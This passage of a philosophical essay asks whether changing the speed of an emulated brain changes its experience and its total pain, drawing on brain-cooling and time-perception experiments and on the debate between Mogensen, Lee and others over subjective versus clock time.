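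To separate his view from Searle's, Dennett argues that electronic computers may never be able to control "swift, intelligent, intentional activity" as a human brain does, though he isn't convinced that this is true. If each neuron used its large molecules to work out when to fire, a computer that had to simulate those molecules might never keep up with them. He compares this to insisting that the software for President Reagan's missile shield could certainly be written, although it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile.

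Like the missile software, the woman at $k = 0.1$ is too slow for her surroundings. She can't catch the cup, follow a conversation or cross a road. The woman at $k = 10$ loses much less competence. She has more than four seconds to think about the falling cup, and if she fails to catch it, the robot arm is the cause. So on Dennett's account, being too slow for the world is a serious defect and being too fast is mostly an inconvenience. But the kitchen is about equally strange to both women, so their experience doesn't show the same asymmetry.

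A machine too slow for the world may not count as a "mind" in Dennett's sense, but he doesn't conclude that it lacks consciousness, and it would be a mistake to do so. Suppose the woman runs at $k = 0.1$ in her closed kitchen, where she copes well. The engineers then swap the emulated microphone for a real one. Her neurons and their rules are unchanged, but she now hears squealing. She would be bewildered, and it is hard to be bewildered without being conscious. If consciousness required competence in the actual surroundings, she would have lost it at the swap.

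Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, who developed the best-known sensorimotor theory of experience, hold that seeing is something people do. Seeing a cup is partly knowing, in a practical way, how its appearance would change if one moved one's eyes or walked around it. In the closed kitchen, the emulated cup responds to the woman's movements with the same delays in emulated time as before, so the theory implies that speed makes no difference to what she sees. In the open kitchen at $k = 10$, the view shifts a second later than she expects when she turns her head. On a sensorimotor theory, this changes her visual experience as well as confusing her, at least until she has learned the new pattern.

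Vision treats images that arrive within about 80 ms as simultaneous, according to Stetson and colleagues. At $k = 0.001$ this period takes 80 seconds of laboratory time, so a friend who crosses the room in five seconds leaves at most a faint smear, like a pedestrian in a photograph with a very long exposure. The walls and the stove keep still, so she can explore them by moving her eyes, but she can't do this with the friend. The theory therefore implies that she would see a room with nobody in it, in which a whole day passed in 86 seconds. Her experience would be poorer than ours, but nothing in the theory suggests that she would have none.

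Enactivists such as Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson make the broader claim that a mind arises from a living body's continuing interaction with its environment. Cao's point about coupling with the environment is related to this idea. The implications for the emulated woman depend on whether the emulated kitchen counts as an environment. If it does, she and the kitchen interact at every speed as the original woman and her kitchen did, so the value of $k$ makes no difference. If a mind requires a living body in a real environment, then she has no experience in the closed kitchen even at $k = 1$, and enactivism supports the software claim but not the speed claim.

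A common objection to both theories is that people have vivid dreams while lying still with their eyes shut, so experience can't require interaction at the time. Defenders can reply that a dreamer relies on skills learned while awake, and that dreams are less stable than waking perception. The emulated woman inherits the original's skills, so the reply applies to her too. But if the reply succeeds, it weakens the link between experience and the present pace of the world, and that link was the reason to think an open emulation's speed might affect whether she was conscious.

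### Cooling a songbird's brain

Experimenters can't run a living brain at $k = 0.1$, but they can slow parts of one by cooling them. Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, did this with zebra finches. A male finch sings a phrase of half a second to a second, made of syllables of about 100 ms each, and repeats it almost identically. Two forebrain areas, HVC and RA, were candidates for controlling the timing. HVC sends signals to RA, which passes them on towards the muscles.

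Long and Fee placed a small electric cooling device over HVC on both sides of the brain and let the birds sing. All ten birds sang more slowly, by between 16.9% and 44.9%. Within 6.5 °C of normal temperature, the phrase lengthened by about 2.8% for each degree of cooling. The song stretched by a similar amount at every timescale, with 2.9% per degree for the structure within syllables and 3.2% for the interval from the start of one phrase to the start of the next. In four other experiments, they cooled RA by as much as 10 °C, and the timing didn't change after they allowed for the slight cooling of HVC that this caused. The cooling did affect the neurons in RA, because their spontaneous firing in anaesthetized birds fell to less than half its usual rate.

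Cooling slowed the birds' song, with $k$ between about 0.7 and 0.85, but the pitch of the notes stayed almost the same. A uniform slowdown would have lowered the pitch too, as playing a recording at 0.7 times its normal speed does. The pitch held because cooling slowed the sequence of commands but not the vocal organ. Even the sequence didn't stretch quite evenly, since the silent gaps between syllables lengthened slightly more than the syllables did.

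*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (2013) reports that seven male canaries sang stretched syllables while HVC was up to 5 °C colder than normal. When the experimenters cooled it further, many of the complex syllables split into shorter pieces. *A circular model for song motor control in Serinus canaria* (2015) explains the splitting with a loop in which HVC receives signals back from deeper parts of the brain. The model assumes that cooling both lengthens the bursts of activity in HVC and delays the returning signals. At low temperatures, the bursts and the returning signals no longer line up in time. The neuron with unscaled fibre delays failed for a similar reason.

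Finches also speed up and slow down naturally. A male sings faster to a female than he does alone, and *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo* (Aronov and Fee, 2012) found that his brain warms up when he sees her, which largely explains the difference. So the speed factor of part of a living brain drifts by a few per cent over a day. Nobody knows whether the finch experiences this change or, if so, what the experience is like.

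*Mild Focal Cooling Decouples Dendrites to Reconfigure Cortical Output* (Habibi Matin, Xiao and Jayant, 2026) is evidence against treating cooling as a simple change of speed. The experimenters cooled the surface of the part of the mouse cortex that processes whisker touch. The surface became about 14 °C colder, but tissue 0.6 mm down cooled by less than 4 °C, and some large neurons extend through both. In slices of brain tissue, cooling made the upper branches of these neurons respond more strongly to input, while the same cooling had little effect on the lower branches. It also weakened the connection between the upper branches and the cell body. The mice kept moving their whiskers at the same rate, but they became worse at telling which of two neighbouring whiskers had been touched, and recovered when the cortex warmed up again. In this case, cooling changed what single neurons compute,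 which a uniform change of speed would not do.

### Rats, fevers and the length of a second

The finches show that cooling can slow what an animal does. Testing whether it also changes how long an interval seems requires an animal that reports durations. In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023) trained rats to judge whether the gap between two tones was shorter or longer than 1.5 seconds. The rats poked their noses into one port for "short" and another for "long", and received water for correct answers.

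The striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions, goes through a regular sequence of states during such an interval. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, had already found that the sequence ran faster when rats judged an interval to be long and slower when they judged it to be short. This was a correlation, so Monteiro and colleagues set out to change the speed themselves, using silver probes to cool the striatum by 5.1 °C or 2.7 °C, or warm it by 1.5 °C.

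They expected a simple result. Suppose the striatum runs at a speed $k_s$ relative to normal, and the rat answers "long" if the sequence has got past the state it normally reaches after 1.5 seconds. The rat's boundary between short and long then moves to

$$T^* = \frac{1.5}{k_s} \text{ seconds}$$

If cooling reduced $k_s$ to 0.9, for example, the boundary would be about 1.67 seconds, and the rat would wrongly classify a 1.62-second gap as short. If warming raised $k_s$ to 1.1, the boundary would be about 1.36 seconds, and the rat would wrongly classify a 1.38-second gap as long.

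Cooling the striatum shifted all eleven rats' judgments towards "short". Six of the rats were also tested with warming, which shifted their judgments towards "long", and with stronger cooling, which shifted them further towards "short". Cooling the motor cortex above the striatum in four other rats had a much weaker effect. This is good evidence that the speed of activity in the striatum helps cause these judgments.

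It is also a small version of the open case. The tones came at their usual pace while part of the brain that timed them ran slow, and the rat misjudged them as an open emulation with $k$ a little below 1 would. But the rest of the rat did not slow down with its striatum. Its movements to the ports didn't stretch as its judgments did, and both warming and cooling made it move slightly more slowly on average. The recordings that showed how temperature stretches neural activity came from other rats under anaesthesia. In those rats, both warming and cooling also lowered the neurons' usual firing rates, so temperature affected more than speed even inside the striatum.

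Local changes of this kind seem to occur in ordinary life. *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing* (2025) describes neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum whose activity climbs before an animal moves. The activity climbs faster before an early movement than before a late one, so the brain may time movements by changing the speed of the climb. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* (2025) concludes that the brain represents time in several ways, all based on activity it generates itself. If so, a probe in one place slows one of several timers.

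Fever warms the whole brain, so it comes closer to a uniform change. In 1933 the physiologist Hudson Hoagland reported that his wife, who had a high fever, counted too fast when he asked her to count at one per second. He proposed that our sense of time is paced by a chemical process that runs faster when warm. John Wearden and Ian Penton-Voak reviewed the later experiments in 1995 and found that heating people generally sped up their timing, with less evidence about cooling.

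*Frequency matters* (Hines, Poulter and colleagues, 2023) explains the effect with a simple pacemaker. Suppose the brain has learned that ten cycles of some rhythm make a second. If heat speeds up the rhythm so that ten cycles pass in 0.9 seconds, a person who tries to produce one second stops too early. Someone who estimates an interval with the same fast pacemaker counts too many cycles and overestimates it, as the warmed rats did. Hines and colleagues suspect that a rhythm in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, may be this pacemaker, but the evidence comes mostly from rodents.

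Even heating the whole body doesn't speed everything up together. *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (2019) describes people who sat in warm water and then tried to reproduce an interval they had learned earlier, but stopped too soon. The people whose intervals shrank most also seemed to take in evidence more slowly when making a choice, whereas a general speed-up would have made them take it in faster. Some participants found the warm condition hard and may have lost concentration.

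The changes are also small. If human timing varied with temperature as much as the finches' song does, a two-degree fever would amount to a speed factor of about 1.06. In all of these experiments, people or animals judge an interval by counting, pressing a key or choosing a port. The results show that the speed of some neural processes affects how long outside events are judged to last. They don't show whether the interval also felt longer or shorter, and for a rat that question may not be answerable. Hoagland would have got the same result if his wife had felt each second at its normal length but counted too fast because she was restless.

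### Reading a watch while falling

People in accidents often say that everything happened in slow motion. If their brains really sped up for a few seconds, they would be natural examples of an open system at $k > 1$. The world should then have looked to them much as the kitchen does to the woman at $k = 10$, though with a weaker effect, and they should have been able to see things that are normally too fast to see.

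Stetson and colleagues tested this by dropping volunteers backwards from a tower into a net 31 metres below, a fall of 2.49 seconds. Each volunteer wore the flickering display on one wrist, with each cycle set 6 ms shorter than the shortest he or she could read on the ground. If fear sped up vision, the digits should have become readable during the fall.

Seven of the volunteers also used a stopwatch to show how long a fall took, once after watching somebody else fall and once after falling themselves. Their estimates averaged 2.17 seconds for the other person's fall and 2.96 seconds for their own, which is 36% longer. They overestimated their own fall by about a fifth and underestimated the other person's.

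If the whole brain had sped up by 36%, a daytime threshold of 47.4 ms would have fallen to about 35 ms, well below the 41.4 ms at which the display was running for the average person. Stetson and colleagues calculated that the volunteers should then have read about 79% of the digits correctly, but they did no better than people who stayed on the ground. A 36% speed-up in an emulation would have been immediately detectable with the same display.

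Stetson and colleagues suggest that the fall seemed long in hindsight because frightening events leave richer memories. They didn't measure memory, so this is a guess, but it loosely fits a study of novice skydivers described in *The mind's clock in sport* (2026). Skydivers who reported more fear remembered the jump as longer, and those who reported more excitement remembered it as shorter.

The stopwatch result comes from seven people, who all gave their estimates after landing, so it can't show how long the fall felt while it was happening. The experiment is still strong evidence against the idea that fear speeds up the whole brain. But the volunteers' thoughts may have raced while their vision kept its usual pace, and that would be enough for Phillips to explain why a fall can seem long.

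## Whether a faster mind has more experience in an hour

The volunteers who fell from the tower remembered a long fall, but their vision did not speed up, so the experiment gives no reason to think they had more experience in those 2.49 seconds. An emulated brain running at $k = 10$ might have more experience than the original in the same amount of time. Suppose the woman in the closed kitchen has a steady toothache for the length of the song. Suppose also that changing her speed affects neither the existence nor the character of her experience, so that every moment of the ache is as bad in the fast run as in the original. How much pain has she had by the time the song ends?

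The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two colleagues proposed measuring how good or bad an episode was by taking the intensity of the feeling at each moment and adding it up over time. Lee, who discusses their proposal, points out that the result depends on which time one adds over. If $u(t)$ is the intensity of the ache at wall-clock time $t$, there are two candidate totals:

$$A_{\text{wall}} = \int u(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad A_{\text{em}} = \int u(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

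They agree for any living person, because $k = 1$, but disagree for the emulated woman. Suppose the ache has an intensity of 5 on some scale throughout the song.

| Run | Length by the wall clock | Total over wall-clock time | Total over emulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 10$ | 24 seconds | 120 | 1,200 |
| $k = 1$ | 240 seconds | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| $k = 0.001$ | 240,000 seconds | 1,200,000 | 1,200 |

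An *objectivist* thinks that the actual length of an experience determines its value, and a *subjectivist* thinks that its subjective length does. The names come from Vacchablogga's philosophy blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020).

### An hour of pain at double speed

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky state the subjectivist position as the principle that wherever the duration of an experience matters in its own right, its subjective duration is what counts. They say that they are formulating this principle and not arguing for it. They imagine an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches through a camera as somebody drops a coffee mug. One second in the room is about 17 minutes for the emulation, so it finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails before the mug lands. If a court sentenced this emulation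 to four years in prison, four years on the court's calendar would be 4,000 years for the emulation, while four years of emulated time would be over in 35 hours. If the emulation and a human being were both in pain and a doctor needed ten minutes to reach them, the emulation would experience a wait of almost a week.

Their measure of subjective duration is close to emulated time, which always equals clock time in a living brain. It doesn't track how long something seems. They discuss a drug user whose thoughts race on cocaine, and suggest that the brain is moving from one thought to the next more quickly while its basic computations run at about their usual speed. On their usage, this person gets no extra subjective time.

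Felt duration differs from emulated time because it varies even at $k = 1$. People report that time passes slowly when they feel bad and quickly when they feel good. If felt duration determined how much an experience counts, an ordinary hour of misery would count for more than an equally intense hour of happiness. Mogensen notes that this could explain why some philosophers hold that happiness can't make up for suffering of the same intensity and length. Measuring experience by emulated time doesn't imply this asymmetry.

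Lee tests the subjectivist intuition with a choice between two sessions of pain, each an hour long by the clock and equally intense at every moment. Just before one of them, someone will double the speed of all the processing in your brain, and you know that this hour will be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks the commonsense choice is the session without the speedup, and that this would hold even if the clock lengths differed, as long as the sped-up session remained subjectively longer. Clock time would still matter for practical reasons, since a pain that lasts all day takes up time you could use for other things.

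Experiments by Kahneman and others show that people remember pain badly, which doesn't help to choose between two measures of it. People judge a past pain mostly by its peak and its end, and they sometimes prefer a pain with a milder stretch added to the same pain without it. Lee points out that these preferences break a rule most people accept on reflection, that adding something bad to an episode can't improve it.

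A critic could also say that the double-speed hour seems worse because the sufferer has twice as many thoughts in it, and so twice as many chances to despair. That is true, but it doesn't help the objectivist, because each despairing thought takes half as long, so the hour contains no more despair by the clock than an ordinary one.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft master's thesis in bioethics, uses a longer example, borrowed from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade, where somebody lifts a headset off you and asks for a turn. Your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. The author compares this with an ordinary game of a few minutes, and with a game that only implants memories of a long life when you first plug in. The decades lived at high speed seem to matter far more than either alternative. The player with implanted memories wakes up remembering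 the same life, so the intuition isn't only about memory. It depends on the belief that the other player really went through those decades. The author finds it hard to say what makes the difference, since an objectivist can agree that every moment of the fast life took place and still hold that they add up to only a few minutes.

### Simone's recorded life

Mogensen's "Welfare and Felt Duration" contains the most careful argument against the subjectivist intuition. Part of it addresses a thought experiment that many people find persuasive. Tiny probes enter Simone's nervous system at birth and record its activity in molecular detail until she dies. People then use the recording to build digital simulations of her whole life and run them at different speeds, so that some finish in less than an hour and others take decades. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that the simulated Simones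 are conscious and have exactly the experiences that Simone had.

If Simone lived for 80 years, a run of one hour has a $k$ of about 700,000. Ten hours of labour pain would pass in a twentieth of a second. An objectivist has to say that, as far as that pain goes, the fast Simone has hardly suffered. Many people find this incredible, and reason as follows:

1. Each simulated life feels exactly the same from the inside as Simone's own life.
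2. So, as far as welfare depends on how a life feels, all these lives are equally good.
3. The lives differ enormously in clock time but not in felt duration.
4. So the felt duration of pains and pleasures is what counts, and not their clock time.

Mogensen accepts that if the lives are equally good, felt duration plausibly explains why. But he denies that we have good reason to believe they are equally good. He thinks two arguments could support the claim that they are. One relies on the fact that the subject can't tell the lives apart, and the other on the fact that every run carries out the same computation.

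### One second and two seconds of the same pain

Two lives can be indistinguishable from the inside at one moment without feeling the same as a whole. Mogensen gives the example of a person who has been in pain for one minute but falsely remembers five earlier minutes of it. She can't tell her situation from that of someone at the end of six real minutes of pain, but her experience is clearly less bad. The two are indistinguishable only during the final minute. To compare whole experiences, we have to compare them moment by moment, which requires a rule for pairing the moments of one with the moments of the other.

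Pairing the moments of the two lives by the clock won't give the result the subjectivist wants. Half an hour into the one-hour run, Simone is 40, while half an hour into the original she is a newborn. Pairing them by subjective time makes the lives match, but it assumes that subjective time is the right measure. Mogensen thinks that each choice begs the question. Under a neutral rule, two experiences would be indistinguishable if *some* one-to-one pairing of their moments left the subject unable to tell the moments in any pair apart.

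His objection to the neutral rule is a mind with almost no memory. It holds on to the last few milliseconds, enough to have an experience at all, and nothing earlier. It comes into existence, feels a pain of constant intensity for one second, and ceases to exist. Now let the same mind feel the same pain for two seconds. Pair each moment $t$ of the short pain with the moment

$$f(t) = 2t$$

of the long one. Every moment of either pain has exactly one partner, and no pair of partners differs in any way that the mind could detect. By the neutral rule, the two pains are indistinguishable. But the two-second pain is surely worse, since it is exactly like the other at every moment and goes on for twice as long. So indistinguishable experiences can differ in value, and we can't infer that Simone's lives are equally good from the fact that she couldn't tell them apart.

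Mogensen's forum post *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* drew an objection to this step. The numbers between 0 and 1 can also be paired one-to-one with the numbers between 0 and 2, but the two ranges are not the same, so perhaps the rule was never plausible. Mogensen replied that his rule also requires each moment to be indistinguishable from its partner, whereas 0.7 is easy to tell from 1.4. That answer seems right. The rule is a fair attempt to say what "exactly the same from the inside" means, and anyone who rejects it would need to propose a better one.

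One possible objection is that a perfectly uniform pain may be a poor guide to richer experiences, because it has no landmarks and so can be paired with itself in countless ways. In the emulated kitchen, the woman's toothache runs alongside a song, and only one pairing matches every note and every thought in the fast run with its counterpart in the original. This objection would be awkward for a subjectivist to rely on. If the amount of pain is definite only when a song is playing, switching off the radio could change how much a toothache hurts in total.

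An emulation with a step of 0.1 ms could produce the two-second pain in two ways. It could run at $k = 1$ for two seconds and take 20,000 steps, or it could run at $k = 1/2$ for two seconds and take 10,000. Mogensen's mind carries on for longer, which corresponds to 20,000 steps. The total pain over emulated time is then twice that of the one-second pain, so a subjectivist who measures experience by emulated time agrees that the two-second pain is twice as bad. The example therefore refutes the rule about indistinguishability but not the measure by emulated time. The slow version, with 10,000 steps spread over two seconds, would count against that measure only if we were as sure as in Mogensen's case that the two-second pain is worse than the one-second pain, and many people won't be.

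A subjectivist who accepts this defence can no longer say that only what the subject could notice matters, because the memoryless mind can't tell 10,000 steps from 20,000. Simone's lives will be equally good because the same amount of processing takes place in each, and not simply because they feel the same. The defence also works only if there is processing to count. In a brain, a steady pain comes from neurons that keep firing. If a mind's state really stayed fixed, then $F(x) = 0$, and multiplying by $k$ would change nothing. Its emulated time would be only a number in the program's counter, and it is hard to see why a larger number should mean more pain.

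### Whether the same computation is enough

The other argument for thinking Simone's lives are equal is that a Turing machine's sequence of configurations contains no durations. Mogensen replies that this argument "fetishizes a well-known limitation" of abstract models. A model that leaves out time can't show that time is unimportant.

The example of the brain that undergoes the same physical events twice as fast was meant to avoid this reply, since it doesn't assume that minds are computations. Mogensen has answered that the reply still applies, because any account that lists the brain's states in order but omits how long they last is as incomplete as a description of a Turing machine. When a critic asked him which observation such an account would fail to explain, he could name only the fact that experience unfolds in time.

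That seems a weak reason to think the account lacks anything that matters here. With the missing durations added, the model correctly predicts that the fast Simone's labour lasts a twentieth of a second, but we still can't infer from it whether a twentieth of a second of such processing is less bad than ten hours of it. Mogensen doesn't claim that we can. He presents his reply as removing a bad argument for equality, not as an argument against equality, and in an earlier version of the paper he allowed that perhaps neither kind of duration is fundamentally important.

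### Racing thoughts

Mogensen also argues that if felt duration matters, a good theory of what it is should explain why it matters. He examines the two kinds of theory he finds most attractive and concludes that neither does.

Phillips and Arstila hold that an event feels long when a lot of thinking, or shifting of attention, accompanies it. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain of the same intensity should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster relative to outside events. Racing thoughts could make a pain worse by drawing attention to it or by encouraging the sufferer to expect catastrophe, but they would do so by making it more intense.

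One objection is that describing pain in terms of firing neurons also makes it seem unimportant, although pain obviously matters. Perhaps any analysis makes its subject seem less important. Mogensen answers that it is controversial whether pain is nothing more than firing neurons, and that materialists can at least try to explain why we see its badness only from the inside. The theory of racing thoughts already describes experience from the inside, so any importance should be apparent to us.

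The author of *The Subject in Subjective Time* suspects that we misjudge the case because we imagine only some of our thoughts speeding up. That is the familiar feeling of a racing mind. If we sped up every mental process, including those that do the perceiving, at some point it would stop seeming that our thoughts were racing and start to seem that the world had slowed down. On this account, what has changed is the subject to whom the pain is happening. The author therefore proposes to add up experience over the subject's own progress, $T$, instead of over clock time:

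$$\int E(t)\,T'(t)\,dt$$

Here $E(t)$ is the value of the experience at each moment, and $T'(t)$ is how fast the subject is unfolding. For an emulation, $T'(t)$ would be $k(t)$, so the formula gives the total over emulated time. Mogensen asked in response why we should identify the subject with the stream of thoughts and not with the feelings. A mind that had feelings but no thoughts could still suffer, whereas one without feelings seems hollow even if it has thoughts. The author finds this hard to answer, so the proposal remains tentative.

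The disagreement about racing thoughts has less bearing on the closed kitchen than it first appears to, because the woman's thoughts, her toothache and the song all speed up together. Her thinking is no faster relative to anything she perceives. Mogensen may be right that quicker thoughts don't make a pain worse, but we can't infer anything from that about a run in which the pain speeds up too.

### Frames and gaps

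On other theories, experience comes in separate frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. Mogensen argues that these theories can't simply treat a frame of pain as the unit of pain and conclude that more frames must be worse, because a mind could be conscious continuously, without frames. Such a mind would have no number of frames at all, or infinitely many, or exactly one for each unbroken stretch of consciousness. On the last option, eight hours of pain between two dreamless sleeps would be no worse than one second of it. Anyone who thinks the number of frames matters therefore has to explain why, and Mogensen can think of two explanations.

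On the first explanation, a mind with more frames per second can follow rapid changes in a pain that a slower mind would blur together. Some philosophers also hold that the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity, so that one very intense moment and one mild one are worse than two moderate ones. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a throbbing pain alternates between 2 and 8. The average badness is $(4 + 64)/2 = 34$ for a mind that feels each throb, and 25 for a mind that feels only the average intensity of 5, so higher resolution makes this pain 36% worse. Mogensen admits that the averaging is a conjecture and that the explanation does not apply to a pain of constant intensity. It also does not apply to a uniform speed change in a closed emulation, because the throbs speed up by the same factor as the frames and the woman feels the same peaks. It would apply to an open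 emulation that received a throbbing signal from the real world.

Mogensen's other explanation supposes that consciousness flickers. Each conscious percept lasts $x$ milliseconds, and a gap of $y$ milliseconds without any consciousness follows it. We wouldn't notice the gaps, since an experience can present a pain as continuous without being continuous itself. If a higher frame rate packed the percepts more closely without shortening them, it would fill more of each hour with pain, which would certainly be worse. But it couldn't go on doing so forever. At the normal rate, pain fills a fraction $x/(x+y)$ of the time, and it can't fill more than all of it, so the most that a higher frame rate can do is to multiply the pain by

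$$\frac{x+y}{x} = 1 + \frac{y}{x}$$

Nobody knows how long percepts and the gaps between them really last. If percepts lasted 100 ms and gaps 300 ms, an hour of pain would contain 15 minutes of conscious suffering, and no increase in frame rate could make that hour more than four times worse. For an hour to be a million times worse, our own percepts would have to fill only a millionth of our waking lives, or about a twentieth of a second per day.

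The cap is a problem for anyone who uses gaps to explain why a mind running a million times faster suffers a million times more per hour. However, it assumes that percepts stay the same length when the frame rate rises. Mogensen says he knows of no reason to believe this, and a uniform speedup shortens them. At $k = 10$ the percepts last 10 ms and the gaps 30 ms, so pain still fills a quarter of the time. An hour in the laboratory contains 15 minutes of conscious pain at every speed. The toothache that included 60 seconds of conscious pain during the original song includes six seconds during the fast one. This is a purely objectivist result. Mogensen acknowledges that his explanation was objectivist all along, because on his account the pain is worse when it takes up more clock time.

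Michael St. Jules, commenting on Mogensen's forum post, raised the possibility that percepts have no duration. Measuring a lifetime's pain by clock time would then give a total of zero, which can't be right, so we would have to count percepts instead. Twice as many percepts would be twice as much pain, with no upper limit. Mogensen called the objection interesting and compared it to other puzzles about things of zero size, such as possible events that have a probability of zero. Instantaneous percepts are hard to reconcile with the hundreds of milliseconds the brain needs to produce one, though a slow process could in principle have an instantaneous result.

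### Idle time on a chip

A commenter on Mogensen's post pointed out that changing a digital processor's clock speed doesn't change the speed of the signals inside it. At each tick the signals run through the circuits and settle, and the chip then waits for the next tick. A lower clock speed lengthens only the waits. If a period of unconsciousness in the middle of a pain doesn't add to the pain, perhaps these waits don't add to it either.

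A computer that needs 0.1 ms to simulate each 0.1 ms step can be slowed to $k = 0.001$ by making it wait. The song's 2.4 million steps then take almost three days, but the computer's signals are moving for a total of 240 seconds, as in the original run. An objectivist who counts only the time when something is happening gets the same total for both runs. Mogensen concedes in a footnote that if consciousness has gaps, the runs of Simone's life might not differ much in the clock time that her experiences occupy.

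So on a single chip, objectivists and subjectivists could agree that changing the clock speed does not change the amount of pain. They would still disagree about a chip whose signals were faster, or about an analogue machine like BrainScaleS, whose voltages change continuously. The objectivist must then accept that the same slow toothache could contain a thousand times more pain on one machine than on another, because one slows down continuously and the other works in bursts. That view is consistent, but the woman's reports, thoughts and neural states would be the same on both machines, and the difference in her welfare would depend on a detail that the engineers probably chose for convenience.

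The other hardware reply is that a digital mind's experience may be a sum of separate items and not an integral over time. If the woman has $N$ percepts during the song, with badness $u_1$ to $u_N$, then the total is

$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i$$

and it doesn't matter how quickly they follow one another. This is subjectivism for minds with frames. But discreteness alone doesn't favour it, as another version of the idea in the same discussion shows. There, time itself is discrete, and the mind has one state for each smallest unit of physical time. A mind that goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 is a conscious moment worth one unit, has a welfare of 2. Slow it to half speed, and every state occupies two units of time, so the sequence becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the welfare becomes 4. Whether the sum changes depends on whether we are counting physical instants or the mind's own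 steps, which is the original disagreement again.

### What has to be added to the moments

Lee's paradox about the five-minute and fifteen-minute pains pairs moments in the same way as Mogensen's example, but Lee draws a very different conclusion. The paradox also applies to the two one-hour sessions that supported the subjectivist intuition. The ordinary hour and the double-speed hour match at every instant of clock time, so on Lee's view the sped-up pain has no intrinsic feature that would make it worse.

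Appealing to how long the pain seems afterwards does not help either. Lee observes that a session of pain hardly becomes more attractive if you learn that someone will tamper with your memory to make it seem short in hindsight. We dread the pain itself, not the later impression of it. Lee concludes that our preferences between longer and shorter pains may have no foundation, and that we should perhaps revise them. This would be a serious problem for hedonists, who judge outcomes by adding up pleasure and pain, and for nearly every other theory of value, since almost all of them give some weight to how much people suffer.

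The dispute comes down to three claims, which can't all be true:

1. Two pains feel the same if their moments match one to one.
2. Two pains that feel the same are equally bad.
3. Two seconds of a steady pain are worse than one second of it.

Vacchablogga's argument for subjectivism rests on the second claim, that two experiences must have the same intrinsic value if what it is like to have them is exactly the same. Someone who accepts both this and the third claim has to reject the first, by saying that a stretch of experience has a felt length over and above its moments. Lee accepts the first claim, so he doubts whether anything supports the third. Mogensen keeps the third, so he gives up the idea that moments which feel the same add up to equal value.

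Like Mogensen, subjectivists who measure pain by emulated time think that two seconds of pain at ordinary speed are worse than one, and that the mind in pain couldn't tell the difference. So they also need something besides how the moments feel to determine the amount of pain. They say it is how much of the underlying process takes place, whereas objectivists say it is how long the process takes, though the two measures have agreed in every brain that has existed so far.

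Vacchablogga considers and rejects a simple objectivist argument that a ten-minute pain is ten successive one-minute pains, a five-minute pain is only five, and more pain is worse. Vacchablogga replies that more pain is worse only if all else is equal, and here the subjective rate differs. Another problem is that the argument divides the pain into minutes by the laboratory clock. By the clock above the woman's stove, her toothache consists of four one-minute pains at every speed, so the argument works only for someone who already prefers the laboratory clock.

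*The Subject in Subjective Time* compares experience with other things that happen in a brain. A brain run at half speed processes the same number of hormone molecules and fires the same number of spikes during the song. An objectivist total works like photographing the brain at equal clock intervals and adding up what appears in the pictures. The slow brain's spikes would appear in twice as many pictures, but nobody would say that it had fired twice as many spikes. The paper asks why experience should be counted differently.

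If slowing a brain increased its total pain, that might not be unusual, because other quantities also grow as a process slows. A lamp with a steady brightness gives out twice as much light if it stays on for twice as long. Pain may be more like the light, or more like the number of spikes, which is the same at both speeds. If a pain intensity of 5 works like brightness, the total grows with clock time, so slowing the brain produces more pain. If it is an amount per unit of the brain's own activity, slowing the brain spreads the same total over more clock time. Assuming that every moment feels the same at both speeds doesn't settle this, because a moment has no length, and the dispute is about how to get a total from moments.

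Jason Schukraft, who has studied whether animals experience time at different rates, gives a related argument for subjectivism. Two people may receive the same electric shock and suffer differently, and what matters morally is how bad the shock feels, not how strong the current is. Schukraft sees no reason to treat duration differently. Mogensen answers that the strength of the current corresponds to the length of the *stimulus*. If you touch a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts, not how long your hand was on the metal, and a clock can time the sensation as easily as the contact. He adds that caring about how long a sensation seems to last would be like caring about how intense it seems rather than how intense it is. This is a good answer to someone who relies on apparent duration, but it has less force against emulated time, which isn't a matter of how anything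 seems. In the fast run, the emulated stove, hand and sensation all go ten times faster, and the disagreement is over which clock should time the sensation.

Extreme cases make objectivism harder to defend. Suppose the woman has her toothache on an analogue machine whose speed falls exponentially, as in the run that never gets beyond the first minute of the song. Emulated time never exceeds 60 seconds, so by that measure her pain adds up to at most $5 \times 60 = 300$. By the wall clock it grows without limit, although she never reaches the second minute. On the objectivist view, engineers could also make happy emulated people a thousand times better off by running them a thousand times slower, without changing a single thought or feeling. Subjectivists have their own uncomfortable case in Pruss's stack, where a lifetime of agony takes no time at all, but it requires causes that act instantly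 across space, while the objectivist's cases only require slowing down a machine.

Finally, suppose the engineers offer to run the woman's toothache at $k = 10$ for a fee. A subjectivist would advise her to decline, because she would never notice any benefit. The objectivist can reply that Mogensen's memoryless mind wouldn't notice the benefit of one second of pain instead of two, yet ending its pain early would still be a kindness. But ending that pain early prevents half of it from happening. In the woman's case, every spike, every throb and every thought about the dentist still takes place, and the toothache only finishes sooner by an outside clock that she can't see.

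## Units for counting subjective time in fast minds

Suppose the engineers run the woman at $k = 1000$ for one hour by the laboratory clock, and her tooth aches with the same intensity throughout. Robin Hanson expects most emulations to run within a factor of four of this speed, so it isn't an extreme case in writing about emulations. Objectivists and subjectivists agree about everything that happens in her emulated brain during the hour, but they give very different estimates of how much pain she has. To compare their estimates, let an *ordinary hour* be the amount of pain a living person has in one hour of toothache of this intensity.

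### One fast emulation or a thousand copies

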